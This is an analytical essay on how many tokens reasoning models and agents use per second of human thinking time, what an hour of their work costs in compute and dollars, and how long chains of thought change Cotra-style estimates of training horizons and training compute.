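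Individual problems can show much larger gaps. On an AIME problem about apple trees, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b only 268. If a person takes two minutes to solve it, R1 produces 26 tokens per human second, well above speaking speed, and gpt-oss-120b produces 2.2, which is below it. Both models get the right answer in the examples Nous Research published, but R1 writes full sentences and keeps checking its result, while gpt-oss-120b writes clipped notes. Korba's experiment on inner speech had a similar ambiguity.

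More recent comparisons show gaps at least as wide. On the hardest problems in *ThermoQA* (2026), a thermodynamics benchmark, Claude Opus wrote about 53,000 tokens per question, compared with fewer than 3,000 for Gemini and Grok 4, and was about 6 points more accurate. But the counts include reasoning tokens only where the developer's interface reports them, so unreported tokens may explain some of the gap. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), which uses school exam questions, counted reasoning tokens even when the chain was hidden, and found gaps of about fivefold. Models divide text into tokens differently, but this changed the counts for identical prompts by less than 9%.

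Using more tokens doesn't necessarily mean using more computation. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 8,723 tokens on four mathematics benchmarks and got 43.8% right. Qwen-4B-Instruct averaged 3,573 tokens and got 71.8% right. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the larger model performed about 2.7 times as many FLOP per problem even though it wrote less than half as many tokens. For the same human time, the larger model would have a lower token rate and a higher F.

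### When an average rate is good enough

No single conversion rate between tokens and seconds of human thinking can hold in every case. GPT-5.5 can sometimes do three minutes of human work without writing any reasoning, and R1 often keeps writing after its answer has become predictable. A forecaster could still use an average rate if it were stable for a given model and type of task, just as a car's average fuel consumption predicts how much fuel a similar trip will take, even though consumption varies along the way.

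Some evidence suggests that it is. When Nous Research changed the numbers in two competition problems, models used almost the same number of tokens as on the originals. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues compared 14 open-weight models on four reasoning benchmarks. The models' rankings by efficiency and by verbosity were stable for every pair of benchmarks, and more stable than their rankings by accuracy.

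Even when models keep the same ranking across tasks, the ratio between their token counts can change. Suppose one model writes four times as many tokens as another on factual questions but 1.5 times as many on mathematics. A conversion between the two models based on factual questions would be wrong by a factor of 2.7 for mathematics. Familiarity with a problem also affects how much models write. Nous Research found that models wrote much less about well-known logic puzzles than about altered versions of them.

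Redundant tokens are a fairly minor problem. Even a 30% cut changes the estimate far less than the choice between the 3.2 tokens per second that Cotra's GPT-3 figures imply and the compute rate of 5,000, which differ by a factor of about 1,600. Using a rate from the wrong model could put the estimate off by a factor of five or more. As the effort-setting study showed, a forecaster also has to check how much the effort setting changes the length of the chain.

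Extrapolating to long tasks is riskier. A one-hour task might consist of 20 three-minute steps, each short enough for GPT-5.5 to do without writing any reasoning. But with a 50% chance of success at each step, it would get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts. To be reliable, it would have to write down intermediate results much more often. If the horizon without a chain of thought keeps doubling every year, models will do more between these written results and should need fewer tokens per human second. The number they actually use may not fall, because developers can use the saved tokens for more checking or harder problems. Nous Research found that successive closed models had used fewer tokens on the same questions, while newer DeepSeek and Qwen models had used more. A forecast covering several years therefore can't assume that today's average will hold for later models.

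## Tokens and inference cost on tasks with known human times

Cotra's method lets a forecaster estimate what an hour of human thinking should cost on a computer, assuming it takes as much computation as a brain performs in an hour. The forecaster can then check whether models that write long chains of thought cost more or less than that.

### The price of an hour of brain computation

At the central brain estimate, that hour comes to 3.6e18 FLOP, enough for a model with 100 billion active parameters to generate about 18 million tokens, ignoring attention. A person talking nonstop for an hour would produce about 12,000 tokens. The model can therefore write up to about 1,500 times as much as a person could say in that hour before it uses more compute than the brain estimate.

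The dollar cost depends on the price of a FLOP. Cotra's figure of $200 million for 2e25 FLOP implies 1e17 FLOP per dollar, so at her 2020 price an hour of brain computation cost $36. An hour of her transformative model, which needs ten times the computation, would cost $360. One H100 chip at its rated speed roughly matches the brain, so an hour of brain computation costs about as much as renting an H100 for an hour. The table uses Cotra's price and some round illustrative ones.

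| Basis | FLOP per dollar | Price of one brain-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 price | 1e17 | $36 |
| H100 at $3 per hour, running at full speed | 1.2e18 | $3 |
| H100 at $3 per hour, running at 30% of full speed | 3.6e17 | $10 |
| 18 million tokens at $1 per million | 2e17 | $18 |
| 18 million tokens at $10 per million | 2e16 | $180 |

Buying tokens can cost far more than renting a fully used chip because the price has to cover idle time and the developer's profit. It also depends on how many customers share the chip. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured an Nvidia B300 running a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The chip wrote 445 tokens per second for a single user and 2,346 in total for sixteen. At the same rental price, each token therefore costs about five times as much if one user has the chip to themselves.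 (They work for a company that is designing a rival chip, and the ratio would be different for a large model.)

Since these prices differ by a factor of 60, a model can cost less than a brain in FLOP and more in dollars.

### A competition mathematics problem

The AIME gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), confirms the earlier figures of 4,600 to 11,400 tokens per response on the 2026 problems, depending on the effort setting. That is 6 to 16 tokens per allotted second, or from just above reading speed to three times reading speed.

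The model uses 16 billion active parameters for each token it writes, so a response takes 1.5e14 to 3.6e14 FLOP. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 7.2e17 FLOP in 12 minutes, about 2,000 to 4,900 times as many. Even at $10 per million tokens, the longer response would cost 11 cents.

Twelve minutes is the time the rules allow per problem, not a measured solving time. If a strong student solves an easy problem in four minutes, the model's rate at the highest effort is 48 tokens per second. If another contestant uses the full three hours and gets five problems right, each correct answer takes 36 minutes and the rate falls to 5. Comparing by correct answer favours the model, because it got every problem right at this setting. The token counts also include the final written solution, so the rate for the chain of thought alone is somewhat lower.

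Most customers would not use the lowest effort setting. DeepSeek's public service offers three presets, at 50, 75 and 100. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, settings between 60 and 80 achieve most of the maximum setting's accuracy with less than half the tokens.

DeepSeek taught the model to respond to this setting by putting a price on tokens during training. It subtracted a penalty from the score of each response in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens, and made the penalty smaller when the requested effort was higher. To explain this choice, DeepSeek considers a problem that the model has a probability p(ℓ) of solving after ℓ tokens. The best length is the one at which a further token adds just enough probability to cover its penalty:

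**p′(ℓ) = k ÷ L**

Here k is the penalty at the chosen effort and L is a fixed reference length. If the benefit of another token declines exponentially, as a × exp(−ℓ ÷ s), the best length is:

**ℓ = s × ln(a × L ÷ k)**

The constants a and s depend on the problem. Halving the penalty lengthens the best chain by a fixed 0.69 × s tokens. If s is 5,000, for example, a 10,000-token chain grows to about 13,500. If a developer halved the penalty when the real price of tokens halved, spending on this problem would fall by about a third. DeepSeek presents the derivation as a local approximation, and real chains need not follow it. But the derivation does show that the rate of 6 to 16 tokens per second depends on the penalty DeepSeek chose as well as on how hard the problems are.

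On harder problems, accuracy can rise almost in proportion to the number of tokens used. When DeepSeek raised the effort from 25 to 100 on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, the average response grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. Tokens per correct answer therefore rose only from about 115,000 to 131,000. Averaged over eight benchmarks, which included many questions the model could already answer at low effort, tokens per correct answer rose by a factor of about 2.2.

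DeepSeek doesn't give human times for these problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad allows 90 minutes per problem, which would also put the longer responses at 16 tokens per second. But the Apex problems come from competitions with different time limits, so the match with AIME may be a coincidence.

### Counting an agent's tokens

An agent works in turns, writing some text, running a command and reading the result before writing again. At each turn the model has to take the whole history into account. Developers and evaluators often count that history as input every time, which makes the total token count much larger than the number of tokens the model writes.

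Suppose an agent takes 100 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. The model writes 50,000 tokens in total, but the inputs add up to about 5 million. More generally, if each of n turns adds c tokens:

**Tokens re-read ≈ c × n² ÷ 2**

If a person needs two hours for the same task, the agent's rate is 7 tokens per human second when counting only the tokens it wrote and about 700 when counting all tokens. Two forecasters could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of 100 for the same run.

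Neither count is proportional to the computation. The operator can store the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, so the model only has to process new ones. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion active parameters to read a token and 16 billion to write one. With a cache, the run in the example would take about 2.4e15 FLOP, or 2.4 seconds of brain computation. If the operator discarded the cache after every turn, the run would take 34 times as much computation, or 82 seconds, still far less than the person's two hours. These figures leave out attention, which matters less in this model than in Kimi K2.6. By DeepSeek's calculation, which gives less weight to low-precision arithmetic, the FLOP per written token rise by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

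Evaluators allow far larger token totals for harder tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied how 12 models' results on seven benchmarks changed with their token budgets, drawing partly on earlier tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The budgets combine input, output and reasoning tokens. The table converts them into brain time for a model with 100 billion active parameters, assuming it processes every token from scratch. The developers don't disclose the real models' sizes, so this is only a guide to scale.

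| Benchmark | Task | Usual budget (tokens) | Equivalent brain time | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 3 seconds | 10 million | 33 minutes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 13 seconds | 5 million | 17 minutes |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 1 million | 3 minutes | 10 million | 33 minutes |
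| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 24 minutes | 10 million | 33 minutes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 53 minutes | 30 million | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Finding security flaws | – | – | 50 million | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| The Last Ones | A simulated network attack in 32 steps | – | – | 100 million | 5 hours 33 minutes |

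Suppose a specialist would need 20 hours for The Last Ones. An agent that used all 100 million tokens would then use about 1,400 tokens per human second, counting re-read context. It would still do less than a third of the computation a brain does in those 20 hours. Without a cache, a model with a trillion active parameters would do almost three times as much computation as the brain, but a cache would probably remove most of the repeated reading.

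Most of such a total is probably re-reading, judging by the figures for SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that its usual limit of 250 turns corresponds to about 16 million tokens, an average of 64,000 per turn. They allowed at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per turn, so most of the 64,000 must be something else, probably the accumulated history. Their software replaced the history with a summary whenever it exceeded 130,000 tokens, about twice the 64,000 average.

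An agent may also need fewer tokens than its budget allows. In one version of the experiment, the agents learned after each submission whether it was correct, and the run ended at the first success. In the other, they got no feedback and continued until they ran out of tokens or kept submitting the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. On SWE-Bench Pro, increasing the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens improved the average score by 0.3 percentage points. Using the full budget as the estimate of tokens needed would nearly double that estimate, even though the score barely improved. On FrontierMath, by contrast, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points, although the gain varied widely between models.

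The feedback helps the agents, and people in timed trials may not get it. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting agents resubmit added 25.2 points when they were told whether they were right and 9.3 when they weren't. A cost estimate based on the runs with feedback would be too low for a job where nobody can tell the agent that its first answer is wrong.

Parallel attempts can also cause confusion between total tokens and waiting time. If five agents each use 10 million tokens on the same problem, the answer takes 50 million tokens, even if only one agent finds it and the user waits no longer than for a single agent. DeepSeek makes this distinction when it trains teams of agents, estimating how long a team takes by adding up the longest sequence of dependent steps, including the time spent running tools. This measures the wait correctly, but the cost includes every agent's work. McFadyen and colleagues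 found that spreading a fixed budget over several attempts helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks where the agent's changes to its computer environment persist.

People and agents both spend time waiting for their tools. If a person's two hours include 30 minutes of watching software tests run, the 50,000 tokens in the earlier example equal 7 per second of total time, or 9 per second of active work. The agent performs no FLOP while its own tests run, but the operator has to store its cache or rebuild it later. For V4.1-Flash, the main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, or about 89 megabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens. The processors that run the tests are a separate expense, and for an agent that trains other models, they could cost more than its tokens.

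### The human time in the calculation

In its January 2026 note on time horizons, METR warns that AIs are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. Dividing tokens by the agent's running time therefore measures the agent's speed, not its task rate. For example, McFadyen and colleagues equate 3.3 hours of running time on TerminalBench with 7.3 million tokens, or about 610 tokens per second of the agent's time. If the same task takes a person ten hours, the task rate is about 200 tokens per second of the person's time.

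Human times depend on several conventions too. METR timed skilled professionals, but notes that top engineers would be faster. It leaves out failed attempts, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When several people completed a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4) and the ordinary average is two and a half. The ordinary average is better for comparing costs, because an employer who hires both people pays for all five hours. METR estimates that switching to it would raise the averages by about 25%, which would lower tokens per human second by about 20%.

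A larger problem is that the human times are noisy. In March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. In METR's model of the noise, averaging four timings would reduce this to a factor of about 1.7. But most of the longer tasks have no human timings, only researchers' estimates, of which 80% are within a factor of four. If an agent uses 5 million tokens on a task that a researcher estimates at eight hours, its rate is 174 tokens per human second, with an 80% range of roughly 43 to 690.

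METR expects these errors to make most of its longest tasks look longer than they are, because the largest values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. If so, the agents' true token rates and hourly costs on these tasks would be higher than those calculated from the listed times.

A forecaster who divides by a model's time horizon also has to allow for the horizon's uncertainty. METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. If a task at the horizon cost $20 to run, the cost per human hour would be $7.40 at the central estimate and $3.40 to $16 over the range.

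None of these figures applies to every kind of work. METR found that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer visually than on software tasks, partly because the models process images poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. The price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, and METR doesn't know why it failed to predict success.

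### Dollars per human hour

Few people had tried to calculate what AI agents cost per hour of human work before the philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). Ord asked METR for its spending on each model and learned that the totals were a misleading measure of this cost. METR tries to measure the best a model can do, so it keeps an agent running until its performance stops improving, and sometimes spends many times more than the agent needed to reach that level.

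Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows how each model's time horizon rises with spending per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same cost per human hour lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord found the lowest such line that touches its curve. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot, because the model does an hour of human work most cheaply there. Beyond it, cost rises faster than task length.

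| Model or person | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour | Cost of one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | – |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | – |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | $525 |
| Software engineer | At best | $120 | – |

By these figures, GPT-5's cost increases about 25-fold as task length increases 2.7-fold, which is a power law with an exponent of about 3.3. A cost per human hour measured on 45-minute tasks would therefore be far too low for two-hour tasks.

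GPT-5's $13 per human hour on the shorter tasks is well below the $36 that an hour of brain computation cost at Cotra's 2020 price, while its $120 on the longer tasks is more than three times that $36. At an illustrative average price of $10 per million tokens, however, $120 buys 12 million tokens, fewer than the 18 million that a model with 100 billion active parameters could write with a brain's hourly computation. The same price would give 360 tokens per human second for the shorter tasks and 3,300 for the longer ones. Many of these tokens would be re-read context, for which developers often charge less, so the rate for newly written tokens could be far lower.

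Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models cost so much more than models from Anthropic and xAI. METR had estimated their costs from the price of an older model, o1, and he suspected that the true costs were several times lower. He notes that the gap is smaller in a later METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars. Some models also submitted their answers only at the last moment, so their curves look flat while they are still making progress and then jump at the end.

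These costs are per attempt, and at the 50% horizon half of the attempts fail. If someone can recognise failures at no cost and each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, a success takes two attempts on average. GPT-5's cost per hour of completed work would then be $26 for the shorter tasks and $240 for the longer ones. In practice, a model may fail the same task every time, and checking its work takes human time. According to METR, some jobs also need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

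### The dispute over whether costs are rising

Ord's larger question is how the cost per human hour changes as models improve. If time horizons and the cost of a task both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, each new model is less cost-competitive with people than the last on tasks at the limit of its ability.

According to Ord, models' parameter counts have grown 4,000-fold over seven years, and the number of tokens they generate per task has grown about 100,000-fold. Over the same period, the time horizon rose from a few seconds to a few hours, or roughly 3,600-fold. Tokens per human second must therefore have risen about 28-fold. If every model used all its parameters for every token, FLOP per human second would have risen about 110,000-fold. The actual increase is smaller because many recent models leave most of their parameters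 idle for each token. Chips have also become cheaper and researchers have found large efficiencies, so the growth in tokens and parameters doesn't show how the cost in dollars has changed.

For dollar costs, Ord relies on METR's chart, in which models with longer horizons tend to cost more per hour. He sees a weak but clear correlation at the sweet spots, and the same pattern at what he calls saturation points, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical uses of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend. But the chart covers only a handful of models, and he didn't plot their costs against their release dates or calculate the strength of the correlation. The pattern may partly reflect differences between developers rather than a change over time.

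McFadyen and colleagues have better evidence about tokens because they compared successive models under the same conditions. On four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer output tokens to solve tasks within their reach, but there was no significant change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the progress came from solving additional tasks and succeeding more consistently. The newest models also tended to gain the most from very large budgets.

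This suggests that a given task can become cheaper while the hardest task a model can do stays expensive. Suppose the hardest task a model can do this year takes a human two hours and costs the model $240. Next year the same task costs $80, and a new model can do six-hour tasks for $1,000 each. The cost of the two-hour task has fallen from $120 to $40 per human hour, but the cost of the hardest task has risen from $120 to $167 per human hour. Ord also expects expensive abilities to become affordable eventually. If the price of a given ability halved every year, an agent that initially cost four times an engineer's wage would match that wage after two years.

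Cunningham (2026), an economist at METR, doubts in *Expenditure on Agents* that many tasks stay in this expensive stage for long. Cunningham argues that, for all but a few tasks, an agent either costs less than a person or can't do the task at all.

Ord's definition of saturation helps explain why there might be so few. If the horizon grows as the tenth root of spending, doubling it takes 1,024 times the money. Suppose an agent reaches saturation on two-hour tasks, where its hourly cost equals an engineer's. Paying ten times the engineer's hourly wage would extend its horizon by only 29%, to about 2 hours 35 minutes. The range of tasks that an agent can do only at a very high price is therefore narrow, and it narrows further if the curve keeps flattening. The rising costs Ord describes could be real and still affect few tasks at any one time.

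Cunningham also expects total spending on agents to be small compared with their value. A company should keep spending until the last dollar brings in only a dollar of value. At that point, spending as a share of value equals the elasticity, the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.1 for agents and 0.8 for people, the company spends 10 cents per dollar of value from agents and 80 cents per dollar from people. The calculation assumes that agents and people contribute independently, which is doubtful when they work together. Cunningham's note is short and unfinished, and has little data for its central claim.

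Comparing people and agents at equal budgets avoids having to choose one hourly price. On Ord's figures, $10 pays for five minutes of an engineer's time or an attempt by GPT-5 at a 45-minute task. With $240, both can attempt a two-hour task, although GPT-5 succeeds only half the time. Above that budget the engineer can do longer tasks than GPT-5, because each further $120 buys another hour of the engineer's work but hardly lengthens the tasks GPT-5 can do.

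## What long chains of thought do to training-horizon estimates

Chains of thought affect how much compute it takes to train a model, as well as to run it. In Cotra's formula, they affect training compute through H, the effective horizon length. A language model trained to predict the next word gets feedback after every token, whereas a reasoning model in reinforcement learning may write 10,000 tokens before a grader checks its answer. At human reading speed, H seems to have grown from a third of a second to most of an hour. Whether a forecaster should accept that increase depends partly on the unit used to measure H, but mostly on how much of what a model learns has to come from such long chains.

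### Why the conversion rate cancels

Multiplying F by H in Cotra's formula cancels the subjective second, which leaves, for a language model:

**Training FLOP = FLOP per token × tokens per data point × number of data points**

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a 10,000-token chain, and a grader scores it once at the end. Generating the chain takes 10,000 tokens × 2e11 FLOP per token, or 2e15 FLOP. The table shows this one data point at four of the conversion rates from earlier sections. The arithmetic is illustrative, not an estimate Cotra published.

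| Basis for the rate | Tokens per subjective second | H | F | F × H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading rate implied by Cotra's GPT-3 figures | 3.2 | 52 minutes | 6.4e11 | 2e15 FLOP |
| AIME time limit, DeepSeek's highest effort setting | 16 | 10 minutes | 3.2e12 | 2e15 FLOP |
| Korba's expanded inner speech | 89 | 1.9 minutes | 1.8e13 | 2e15 FLOP |
| Central brain estimate | 5,000 | 2 seconds | 1e15 | 2e15 FLOP |

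Learning from the chain takes further computation, typically about twice as much as a forward pass over the same tokens takes, but this amount doesn't depend on the unit either.

The cancellation fails if a forecaster takes F from one row and H from another. Combining Cotra's central F of 1e16 with an H of 52 minutes gives 3.1e19 FLOP, which overstates the chain's compute by a factor of about 15,000. Combining an F of 6.4e11 with an H of 2 seconds understates it by a factor of about 1,600.

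The overestimate is easy to make because Cotra's short, medium and long classes all assume an F of about 1e16. Converting the chain at reading speed gives 52 minutes, which falls in the medium class of her table, with a median of 3e34 FLOP. Using the table consistently requires the rate of her own transformative model, about 17 tokens per subjective second. At that rate, a 10,000-token chain lasts 10 minutes and belongs in the short class, while a million-token chain lasts about 17 hours and belongs in the medium class.

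A forecaster can work entirely in tokens for graded chains of thought, but the conversion rate still matters for horizons originally given in human or animal time, such as Cotra's generation times. For the model with 100 billion active parameters, a data point one year long takes 2e19 FLOP at reading speed and 3e22 FLOP at the central estimate of brain compute.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

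The argument that reasoning training lengthens H starts from how little a model can learn from each chain. Ord makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), where he counts the bits of information a model receives for each token it processes.

In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, every token provides some information. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has learned how common each token is has only about 11 bits per token left to learn, and a well-trained model that can use the preceding text has about 3. As a rough check, Ord estimates that GPT-4 has about 1e12 parameters, which can store 3e13 bits, and was trained on about 1e13 tokens, which also works out to 3 bits per token.

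In reinforcement learning on problems with a checkable answer, the model writes a whole chain of thought, and the only feedback is whether it succeeded, which provides at most 1 bit of information. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord uses a round figure of 10,000 tokens per chain, so the model receives at most 0.0001 bits per token, 1/30,000 of what it receives per token in pretraining.

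Agents receive even less information per token from training. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, counting input, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million of those tokens. If a developer trained a model on such tasks and graded each attempt only as pass or fail, the model would receive at most about a millionth of a bit per token it wrote.

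The limit of 1 bit applies only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability s, the result carries on average:

**Bits per chain = −s × log₂(s) − (1 − s) × log₂(1 − s)**

A model that nearly always fails learns little from one more failure. The Dwarkesh Podcast makes the same point by splitting bits per FLOP into samples per FLOP and bits per sample. Long chains reduce samples per FLOP, and for most of training each sample also carries far less information than in supervised learning.

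To put Ord's argument in Cotra's terms, which Ord doesn't do himself, we can ask how many tokens a model has to generate, in chains of 10,000 tokens each, to get the 3 bits of information that a single token provides in pretraining.

| Success rate | Most bits per chain | Chain tokens needed for 3 bits | Equivalent at 3.2 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30,000 | 2.6 hours |
| 10% | 0.47 | 64,000 | 5.6 hours |
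| 1% | 0.08 | 370,000 | 1.3 days |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 2.6 million | 9.5 days |

On this measure, H is longer than the chain, because it takes several chains to provide as much training information as one token of ordinary text. If agent runs are a million tokens long and succeed 50% of the time, each run provides 1 bit, so 3 bits take 3 million tokens, or about 11 days at reading speed.

The calculation treats all bits as equally useful, but Ord points out that much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, while learning whether it solved a problem is nearly always relevant. His figures are also upper limits. A model may fail to absorb much of the information in its training text, and a developer can raise the limit for reinforcement learning by giving partial credit. He therefore accepts that the argument may be much weaker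 than the ratio of a million suggests.

Reinforcement learning has clearly worked, despite the ratio. Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow skills in depth and that its inefficiency shows up as a lack of breadth. He cites DeepMind's game-playing programs as precedents. One was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child, and training on one Atari game usually impeded learning another. If he is right, success on mathematics and coding is poor evidence that developers have avoided the need for long horizons, because Cotra's transformative model has to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person, which requires breadth.

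In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates from OpenAI's benchmark scores that matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI agrees that letting a model write more is often the more efficient way to improve results on tasks it can already do. However, it considers the data on reinforcement learning thin, thinks the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, and notes that training can enable a model to do things that no amount of extra writing would. The comparison is only indirect evidence about H, because poor returns could come from sparse rewards, a shortage of good problems, or a model that has already learned most of what it can from the problems.

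Long chains also take a long time to write, which limits how often a developer can update the model. In a discussion of the forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, one commenter considers a model with 250 billion active parameters running on 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips. It writes 200 chains at once, each at about 40 tokens per second, so a 50,000-token chain takes about 20 minutes. If every update has to wait for complete chains, the developer can make roughly 6,400 updates in three months. A million-token chain takes seven hours at the same speed, which reduces the number of updates to about 315. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training on chains that an older version of the model started. Still, Cotra expected this problem when she wrote that long-horizon training would need thousands of forward passes per second.

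The same commenter estimates that the chips reach 12% of their rated arithmetic speed while generating chains, compared with about 40% in pretraining. A FLOP count therefore understates reinforcement learning's chip time by a factor of about three. The extra chip time should be included in the price per FLOP, not in H.

### Short steps combined into long decisions

In 2020, Cotra described a way around long horizons that resembles what reasoning models do. When people make a decision with distant consequences, she wrote, they can usually explain it as a series of short inferences. An owner might sell a company because the offer is good. The offer seems good because the company isn't worth much more. Justifying a higher value would take many more users, and the owner has no idea how to attract them. Each inference takes seconds, although the consequences of selling take years to play out.

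A developer could train a model on steps of that size, have it combine many of them into a long deduction or a large search, and then train it to produce the conclusion without the intermediate steps. The developer would then repeat the process with the improved model. DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero learned in roughly this way. Its search examined many possible continuations before each move, and its network learned to predict which move the search would choose. The network got feedback on every move as well as the result of each game. Cotra concluded that this approach can turn a problem that looks long-horizon into a short-horizon one.

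Reasoning models follow only part of this plan. They learn most of their individual steps in pretraining, where they get feedback on every token. But when developers reward only the final answer, the model has to learn from a single result how to combine these steps. Ord's argument concerns this part of training.

Distillation comes closer to the second half of the plan. When a developer trains a smaller model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the smaller model gets feedback on every token, so a 10,000-token chain provides 10,000 data points instead of one. The smaller model's horizon is one token again, although someone had to train R1 first. Cotra's version goes further, since her model would learn to reach the conclusion without writing the chain.

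A developer can also shorten the horizon by grading individual steps. Scoring a 10,000-token chain every 200 tokens yields 50 data points, each about a minute long at reading speed. Cotra expected this to work best when judging a step is much easier than producing it, because a small grading model trained on relatively little human feedback could then supervise a large model.

How much this helps depends on the grader's accuracy. Suppose half of the steps are good and the grader makes its mistakes independently. If it is right 90% of the time, each score carries about 0.53 bits, so the chain yields about 27 bits instead of 1. If it is right only 55% of the time, each score carries 0.007 bits, and all 50 together carry less than the single correct result at the end. Cotra's definition of H already allows for this, since she lists noisy or biased stand-ins for the true result among the things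 that lengthen a horizon (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*).

Some skills may carry over from short problems to long ones without special training. In Cotra's example, a large model that practises sums of gradually increasing length would probably learn to handle numbers much longer than any it had seen, because the rules of arithmetic are the simplest way to get all the practice sums right. She also noted that people can plan for periods much longer than a generation, even though evolution never selected them over such periods.

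She didn't expect any of these shortcuts to be ready immediately. They would require a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so she thought developers were more likely to get horizons down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She acknowledged that a more accurate version of her model would make short horizons more probable over time.

### Averaging long and short horizons

Even a skill that needs feedback over a long period may not need much of it. Cotra imagined a program that has to control a complicated body. Learning to move at all is difficult, but feedback comes at every time step. The program must also discover that moving left for 10,000 steps earns a reward while everything else earns nothing. That lesson has a horizon of 10,000 steps but is simple ("keep going left"), so a few examples should be enough. If N data points have a horizon of one step and M have a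 horizon of 10,000, the effective horizon is the average:

**H = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) ÷ (N + M)**

If we count tokens instead of steps, the formula applies to a model that learns from both ordinary text and 10,000-token chains. If 1% of the data points are chains, the average is 0.99 + 100, or about 101 tokens per data point, which is 32 seconds at reading speed. The table shows the same calculation for other mixtures. Its last column gives the compute needed to train Cotra's transformative model, assuming 6e14 FLOP per token and 6.5e14 data points.

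| Data points that are 10,000-token chains | Average horizon (tokens) | At 3.2 tokens per second | Share of all tokens in chains | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 52 minutes | 100% | 3.9e33 |
| 10% | 1,001 | 5 minutes | 99.9% | 3.9e32 |
| 1% | 101 | 32 seconds | 99% | 3.9e31 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 3.4 seconds | 91% | 4.3e30 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 0.6 seconds | 50% | 7.8e29 |

All the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.3e30 FLOP in a year at their full four-bit rating. Training on the mixture with 1% chains of thought would take them about 30 years, and training only on chains would take about 3,000.

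Chains take up 99% of the computation in that mixture, even though the average is only 101 tokens. Ordinary text takes up at least half of the computation only if chains are at most one data point in 10,000. Cotra described this as the view that long-horizon training dominates. If a fraction p of the data must have a long horizon, H is at least p times that horizon, no matter how short the horizon is for the rest. She suggested 1% or 10% as possible values of p.

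One can also reverse the calculation to estimate the average horizon of developers' actual training. If a developer spends as many tokens on 10,000-token chains as on ordinary text, there is one chain for every 10,000 tokens of text, and the average horizon is 2 tokens. If the developer spends ten times as many tokens on chains as on text, the average is 11 tokens. The length of the chains hardly matters, because the same number of tokens makes fewer chains when they are longer. A commenter on *10x more training compute* thought that reinforcement learning might already be catching up with pretraining in chip time during 2025. If chips ran at 12% of their rated speed in reinforcement learning and 40% in pretraining, equal chip time would mean about 0.3 chain tokens for every token of text, and an average horizon of 1.3 tokens.

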